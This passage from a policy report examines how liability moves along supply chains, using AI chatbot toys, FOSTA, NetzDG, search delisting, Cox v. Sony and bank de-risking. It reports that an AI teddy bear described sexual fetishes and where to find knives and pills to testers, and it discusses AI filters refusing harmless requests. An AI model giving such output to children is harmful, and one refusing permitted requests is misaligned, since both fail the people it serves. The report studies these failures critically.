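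The worst example was Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the bear explained sexual fetishes in detail and asked the user which would be the most fun to explore. In tests with a model from Mistral, it told researchers where to find knives and pills and how to light matches. Adults conducted these tests, sometimes with persistent prompting, so they don't show how often a child would have heard such answers, but even one such conversation is a serious failure for a toy sold to young children.

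OpenAI prohibited developers from using its services to endanger or sexualise minors. FoloToy did not enforce that rule, which makes this a clear case of attenuation by a deployer. OpenAI also ran automatic checks, but it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings. Either the checks missed the conversations or OpenAI did not act on the results.

Futurism reported that FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then withdrew all its products. The other toys may have had the same fault, so withdrawing them was not necessarily excessive. About a week later, FoloToy put Kumma and the other toys back on sale after what it called a "full week of rigorous review".

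It is unclear which model powered the bear after that. AFP reported that FoloToy's website listed a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Landymore found OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models among the choices on FoloToy's customer website. When PIRG asked again in early 2026, OpenAI said that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy could have listed models it wasn't using or opened another account. If it had switched to Coze, losing OpenAI harmed it much less than losing PayPal would have harmed itch.io.

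### Who checks the toymaker

OpenAI said in a statement to NPR about the suspension that FoloToy had violated its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). But banning one company didn't solve the wider problem, and a December report by Ars Technica, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, described another toy with similar faults.

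PIRG then tested how carefully model providers checked new customers. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026) reports that PIRG still built a simulated AI teddy bear on Anthropic's platform, as well as on Google's and OpenAI's.

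This arrangement left most of the work of protecting children to toymakers. OpenAI barred children under 13 from ChatGPT but allowed several toy companies to use its models, and said those companies were responsible for keeping minors safe. It also said that it ran classifiers and punished developers who broke its rules. Google prohibited developers from using its AI in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys that sellers claimed ran on Google's Gemini. The sellers may have been lying, but if their claims were true, the toys are evidence of weak enforcement.

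The toy cases support the idea that each firm in a chain may leave expensive safety work to another. But they don't show that FoloToy relaxed its own checks because it trusted OpenAI's, since it may never have tested the bear properly. PIRG was looking for unsafe answers, so its findings provide little evidence of how many harmless questions the more careful toys refused.

Reputation may explain some of the difference between toymakers. Mattel, one of the world's largest, announced a partnership with OpenAI but then delayed its AI toy (The National, 2025). A scandal could damage sales of Mattel's other products, whereas FoloToy was a small company that few parents had heard of. Despite Mattel's caution, two US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission in March 2026 to investigate whether it and other companies were marketing unsuitable AI toys for children (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth,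 *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026).

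## What happened when liability rose or fell

Case reports describe how firms reacted to pressure, but not what they would have done without it. A change in the law gives better evidence, because researchers can compare the same firms before and after it. But governments often act when public anger has already made firms nervous, so the effect of the law can be hard to separate from the effect of the anger.

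### FOSTA and the sites that closed

Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected American websites from most lawsuits and state prosecutions over what their users post. In 2018 Congress removed part of that protection with FOSTA, a law against online sex trafficking. FOSTA made it easier for trafficking victims to sue websites and for states to prosecute the sites. It also made running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate someone else's prostitution a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

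Craigslist removed its American personal ads within two days of the Senate vote on FOSTA, before the president had signed the bill. It said it couldn't take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services". The section had included ads from people looking for a "strictly platonic" friend, which FOSTA did not prohibit. Craigslist was in much the same position as the charity's software firm, which could lose its other nine clients because of one risky one.

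The pressure also reached a firm that had no direct contact with users. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, dropped Switter, a social network for sex workers run by an Australian company. Cloudflare's general counsel told the news site Motherboard that the decision was related to the company's attempts to understand FOSTA, which he called a very bad law. Cloudflare appears to have left a safety margin around a vague rule, though it is unclear how much of the restriction went beyond the law, because Switter's users were selling sex, which is illegal in most of the United States.

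Craigslist and Cloudflare were reacting to a new crime that prosecutors then used much less than firms had feared. In *Sex Trafficking* (2021), GAO found that federal prosecutors had brought only one case under it by March 2021. They had found older racketeering and money laundering laws sufficient for similar cases.

Days before the president signed FOSTA in April 2018, federal agents used older laws to seize Backpage, the largest American site for sex ads. Measurements of what happened to sex workers or trafficking after that month therefore include the effects of both events. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) surveyed 98 sex workers who worked online, and 72% reported that their finances had become less stable. The survey came from a group that opposes FOSTA, and respondents could not easily have separated the law's effects from those of losing Backpage. Craigslist's decision is better evidence,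 because it came before the seizure and the company gave its reason.

In 2023 a federal appeals court interpreted the new crime narrowly, as covering people who aid and abet prostitution. Craigslist did not bring back its American personal ads after the ruling. By then, users had moved to other services, and Craigslist would have gained little from reopening a section it had mostly run for free.

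### NetzDG and two kinds of percentage

Germany's network enforcement law, NetzDG, took full effect in January 2018. It required social networks with more than two million users in Germany to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other unlawful posts within seven days. Networks that systematically failed to do so could be fined up to €50 million, but there was no fine for removing lawful posts. The theory of the cautious intermediary predicts a great deal of over-removal under such a law.

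*Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018) examined the platforms' reports for the first six months and found that the law had not led them to remove posts without reviewing them first. The next six months were similar. According to figures in *Facts and Where to Find Them*, YouTube received complaints about more than 250,000 items in the second half of 2018 and removed 54,644 of them, or at most 22%.

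A low removal rate does not rule out over-removal, because a platform could reject 78% of complaints and still remove many lawful posts if most of the complaints were baseless. Outsiders could not check the decisions because the reports gave only totals, not the posts.

The Future of Free Speech, a research group at Vanderbilt University, seemed to find the opposite. It studied comments that had disappeared from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden. In Germany, 99.7% of the deleted comments on Facebook and 98.9% of those on YouTube were legal. *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* (Mchangama, 2024) suggests that platforms may have been overly cautious because of the fines.

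Both results can be right because they are percentages of different totals. Suppose a page has 10,000 comments, 50 of them illegal, and moderators delete 475 legal comments and 25 illegal ones. Then 95% of the deleted comments are legal, but the moderators have deleted under 5% of all legal comments and missed half of the illegal ones.

The comparison between countries also weakens the link between NetzDG and the deletion of legal comments. At least 87.5% of deleted comments were legal on both platforms in Germany, France and Sweden, even though only Germany had the law. Over 56% of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion, which a page's owner may have deleted for being rude or off-topic rather than to avoid a fine.

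The study could not determine whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted each comment. This is its most important gap for understanding how liability pressure moves along a chain. Mchangama points out that Meta, Facebook's owner, found nearly 95% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. That makes it plausible that Meta deleted many of the comments, but doesn't show that it did. If page owners deleted them, they may have been protecting themselves from liability under other laws. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a French politician's conviction for failing to remove other people's hateful comments from his Facebook page.

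Platforms' own rules also complicate the test. YouTube relied heavily on its Community Guidelines when it handled NetzDG complaints and applied German law to only a little over 10,000 items. Facebook reported complaints about 1,048 items in the same six months, while removing millions of posts under its own rules. In 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for incomplete reporting, because nobody could tell how many complaints under those rules had concerned unlawful posts.

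A platform may write broad rules to attract advertisers or keep its users comfortable. It may also ban more than the law does because a broad ban is easier to enforce and avoids conflict with governments. In the second case, liability pressure has increased restriction, but the additional removals aren't counted as legal removals.

Some of the change began before the law. In the first review of a voluntary EU code on hate speech, platforms removed 28% of the items that expert groups reported. In the second, which the European Commission published in June 2017 while NetzDG was still a bill, they removed 59%. A comparison starting in January 2018 would therefore miss part of the response. The increase doesn't show that companies would have acted without pressure, because governments were already threatening regulation.

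NetzDG probably prevented some harm. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that after the law took effect, anti-refugee crimes fell further in German towns with more far-right social media use, by about 1% for each standard deviation of use. Counting only the lawful posts removed would leave out this benefit.

### Search results and the right to be forgotten

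An earlier European change also did not lead to automatic compliance. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that people could ask search engines to remove outdated or irrelevant results about them. Google's figures, also in *Facts and Where to Find Them*, cover removal requests for about a million web addresses, starting in January 2016.

| Who asked | Addresses requested | Share Google removed |
|---|---:|---:|
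| Private individuals | 858,852 | 44.7% |
| Minors | 55,140 | 78.0% |
| Public figures outside government | 41,213 | 35.5% |
| Officials and politicians | 33,937 | 11.7% |
| Companies | 22,739 | 0.0% |
| On behalf of the dead | 4,402 | 27.2% |

Google refused more than half of the requests and treated politicians very differently from children. It could afford the staff to make these distinctions, which a small host couldn't. The figures don't show how many of its removals were correct. In one case it removed a news article about someone's acquittal for domestic violence, and a court might have decided differently.

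### Cox kept its customers

Copyright is a rare case in which liability fell sharply. In 2018, Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications, an American internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who had repeatedly shared music illegally. Cox had received 163,148 notices from one monitoring firm over about two years. According to Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement*, Cox followed a 13-warning plan and closed 32 accounts, about one for every 5,100 notices.

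The Cox case is strong evidence against the idea that intermediaries always restrict too much. The courts found that Cox lacked the repeat-infringer policy that the copyright safe harbour requires. Cox left the rule largely unenforced, which weakened the liability pressure instead of amplifying it.

Cox may differ from a web host because it loses more revenue by closing an account than a host loses by removing an item. Suppose an internet account earns Cox $600 a year and keeping it open carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 award. The expected loss is $100, so Cox keeps the customer. If the chance rises to one in a hundred, the expected loss is $1,000 and Cox closes the account. A host that earns ten cents from an item would remove it at either level of risk.

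Cox also had better reasons than money to be lenient. As it told the courts, one internet address may serve a whole household, a coffee shop or a university, so a notice often doesn't identify the person responsible. Closing the account would cut off everyone who shared it.

In 2019 a jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion, or $99,830 for each of 10,017 works. A former customer later reported that Cox had cut him off for six months after several complaints, according to TorrentFreak's *ISP Cox Hands Six Month Internet Ban to Alleged Repeat Infringer*. His report is consistent with the verdict having made Cox stricter, but it can't establish that, because Cox had also closed some accounts before the verdict.

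Other providers warned of much larger effects. In the *Brief of Altice USA, Inc., AT&T Services, Inc., Charter Communications, Inc* (2025), seven large companies told the Supreme Court that such lawsuits encouraged mass terminations that would deprive homes, schools and hospitals of internet access. They were asking the court to reduce their own liability, and they described their existing anti-piracy policies as "robust". Cox's 32 closures give reason to doubt that mass terminations were common, at least before the verdict.

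### After the Supreme Court's ruling

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment against Cox. A provider is now liable for its customers' infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowingly serving infringers is not enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) adds that the safe harbour is optional, because it offers a defence and doesn't itself create liability.

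The threat to other providers disappeared within months. Broadband Breakfast's *Labels Drop Copyright Suits Against Verizon, Optimum After Cox Ruling* (2026) gives the sums involved in two of the cases, and Van der Sar's *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* covers the other cases.

| Provider | Amount at stake | After the ruling |
|---|---:|---|
| Verizon | $2.6 billion sought | Record labels ended the case |
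| Altice (now Optimum) | $1.6 billion sought | Record labels ended the case |
| Grande | $46.7 million verdict | Supreme Court set the verdict aside; labels offered to drop the case |
| RCN | Not reported | Film companies dropped their case; RCN asked a court to dismiss the labels' |

It is unclear whether any provider has relaxed its termination rules since the ruling. Cox Communications' *MAJOR VICTORY* (2026) said that day that providers "are not copyright police", but it announced no new policy. There seems to be no public data comparing terminations before and after the ruling. The large providers' earlier rules are also uncertain, because they had never fully explained what led them to close an account.

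Lawyers disagree about how the ruling will affect copyright enforcement. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too broad, warned that providers now have little reason to follow the safe harbour's conditions. National Law Review reports that Cox's own lawyer conceded the safe harbour would do nothing under such a rule. But Suzanne Hengl, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, expects no "material shift" in enforcement, because companies that ignore copyright can still be sued. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, also denies that the Court told providers to ignore infringement.

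One case supports Hengl's caution. A Ukrainian hosting company that had advertised "DMCA Ignored" services tried to use the ruling to escape a $42 million judgment. A federal judge refused, as Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment*. A provider that boasted about relaxing its rules could therefore create evidence against itself. Providers might also hesitate to relax their rules because Congress could restore the old liability and keeping a written policy takes little effort.

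The decision may matter for AI companies whose users produce infringing material. Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues as publishers streamline Anthropic claims* (2026) reports that music publishers suing Anthropic dropped some of their claims, probably because of the decision. But Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* notes that copyright owners can distinguish a company that trained and designed a model from one that only supplied a connection. The ruling covers only copyright, so it would not protect the sexual-health charity if a wrong answer injured someone.

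### Banks and reputation risk

American bank supervision changed in 2025, while the penalties for money laundering stayed the same. Examiners had long considered *reputation risk*, the danger that bad publicity about a customer would damage the bank. Critics argued that this let examiners push banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers. In March 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop considering reputation risk, and the Federal Reserve did the same in June.

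In August 2025 President Trump signed the order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, which required regulators to remove reputation risk from their guidance and to look for banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. Regulators could fine such banks. A bank therefore faced less pressure to close an unpopular account, and now risked a fine if it closed one for one of those reasons.

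The OCC reported in its first findings, in December 2025, that the nine largest national banks had restricted some lawful industries or given them extra scrutiny between 2020 and 2023, before the order. These industries included oil and gas, firearms, tobacco and adult entertainment. Several banks had publicly adopted limits on fossil fuels as environmental policy, so fear of examiners can't explain all of these restrictions.

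As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether banks have closed fewer accounts since. Banks don't routinely publish closures with reasons, and American law forbids them to reveal that they have reported a customer as suspicious. A bank can also keep worrying about its reputation after its examiner stops asking about it.

Earlier evidence on de-risking suggests that the order's effects should differ by type of business. Gun shops and adult businesses should find it easier to keep accounts if banks closed them mainly to protect their own reputations. Money transfer companies should benefit much less, because the order did not remove the expensive money-laundering checks that make them unprofitable to serve.

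### Safe harbours for AI

How an AI safe harbour affects users would depend largely on its conditions. The safe harbour in American copyright law gives hosts a reason to remove material. A law that instead protected AI firms for testing their products and publishing the results would give them less reason to refuse harmless questions.

Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed something close to the second kind in the RISE Act of 2025. It would protect AI developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers publish specified information about their models. It would do little for the charity, whose users are members of the public. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed increasing liability with the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies under product liability rules. They argue that companies take more care when they have to pay for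 injuries.

A safe harbour leaves people harmed by a protected firm to bear their own losses if they can't recover them from anyone else. Cox shows how much misuse a firm may tolerate when it doesn't expect to pay for it. The case also shows that a safe harbour changes behaviour only if firms outside it face real liability, and courts haven't yet settled what that liability is for AI health advice.

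### A right to contest a block

In Fiala and Husovec's laboratory game, a right to contest removals cut wrongful removals by almost half. Mchangama supports such a right for social media and credits the EU's Digital Services Act with strengthening appeals. But the low rate of counter-notices in copyright suggests that few people may use it.

In an invented example, a filter blocks 900 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. Users appeal 90 of the harmless requests and 50 of the harmful ones, and reviewers decide correctly 95% of the time. About 86 harmless requests get through, along with two or three harmful ones. At $2 a review, the 140 appeals cost $280. The harm is small if the block stays in place during the appeal, but more serious if the law requires the firm to restore access first.

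An appeal does little for someone who asks about emergency contraception at midnight and needs an answer by morning. It would help the software firm more, since a wrongly closed account can affect all ten of its clients for weeks. The user also can't appeal unless she knows which firm blocked her, so each firm would have to identify its own blocks. *Facts and Where to Find Them* describes a German proposal for a public clearing house for complaints about wrongful removals, but questions whether such bodies would be practical and affordable.

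### Clear limits on what a customer must police

Safety margins should shrink when a firm knows exactly what its supplier or the law requires. Cox won a clear limit on liability, which the other large providers had asked for. But ARL's *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026) reports that Shira Perlmutter, who heads the US Copyright Office, described a "hole in the law" and suggested that providers now have weaker incentives to curb infringement. ARL, which represents research libraries, would probably oppose a law to fill that hole.

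Perlmutter also recommends another way to set a clear limit. In *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), she proposes letting courts order internet providers to block foreign sites devoted to piracy, without deciding whether the providers are liable or making them pay damages. A provider would then have to block the sites the judge named and would have no reason to block more as a precaution. Copyright owners support the idea, and a software industry witness told Congress that the Cox ruling had made it more urgent, according to Copyright Alliance's *Hearing Confirms Congress is Moving Ahead with Legislation to Protect Creators*.

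A clear site-blocking order can still leave open who must obey it, and two competing bills differ on this point. Van der Sar explains in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability* that one bill covers virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, and gives internet providers broad protection from liability. The other excludes those networks but covers more small providers.

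Courts are slow, however, and harmful material stays available while they decide. Numerous claimants have also used forged court orders to persuade Google to remove search results, as the law professor Eugene Volokh found.

An AI supplier could set a clear limit by contract, without involving a court. It might require the charity's software firm to suspend any user within 24 hours of the supplier reporting them, but not to read every conversation or guess which topics the supplier dislikes. The firm could then drop its keyword list without endangering its account, but misuse would continue until the supplier noticed it. With FoloToy's teddy bear, OpenAI acted only after a consumer group published its tests, so a supplier that takes over the checking must be able to detect misuse itself.

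### Verified access for professionals

Suppliers block some requests because they can't tell a nurse or a security researcher from someone with bad intentions. With verified access, a supplier relaxes the filter for people who prove who they are, as Anthropic does for approved users of Mythos. This should reduce false refusals for those users without weakening the filter for everyone else. No published comparison seems to show how much false refusals fall, or how often approved users misuse their access.

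An approved account may receive answers that the ordinary filter would block, so a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password could do more damage than an ordinary user. As with the forged court orders, applicants may fake credentials when the reward is large enough. Continued monitoring of approved accounts would limit the damage but bring back some of the cost and privacy concerns.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes protecting good-faith safety researchers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. Independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies, because companies choosing alone may favour people unlikely to criticise them. The same approach could work for health services if a professional body confirmed a clinic's status once and every supplier in the chain accepted it.

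The charity's nurses could probably qualify for the relaxed filter, but the people who write to its chatbot at night could not, and many would not want to identify themselves to ask about an infection. So the supplier would have to verify the charity as an organisation and extend the relaxed filter to its anonymous users. The charity would then risk losing its approval whenever one of them misused the chatbot, so it would need the supplier to promise to block that user first.
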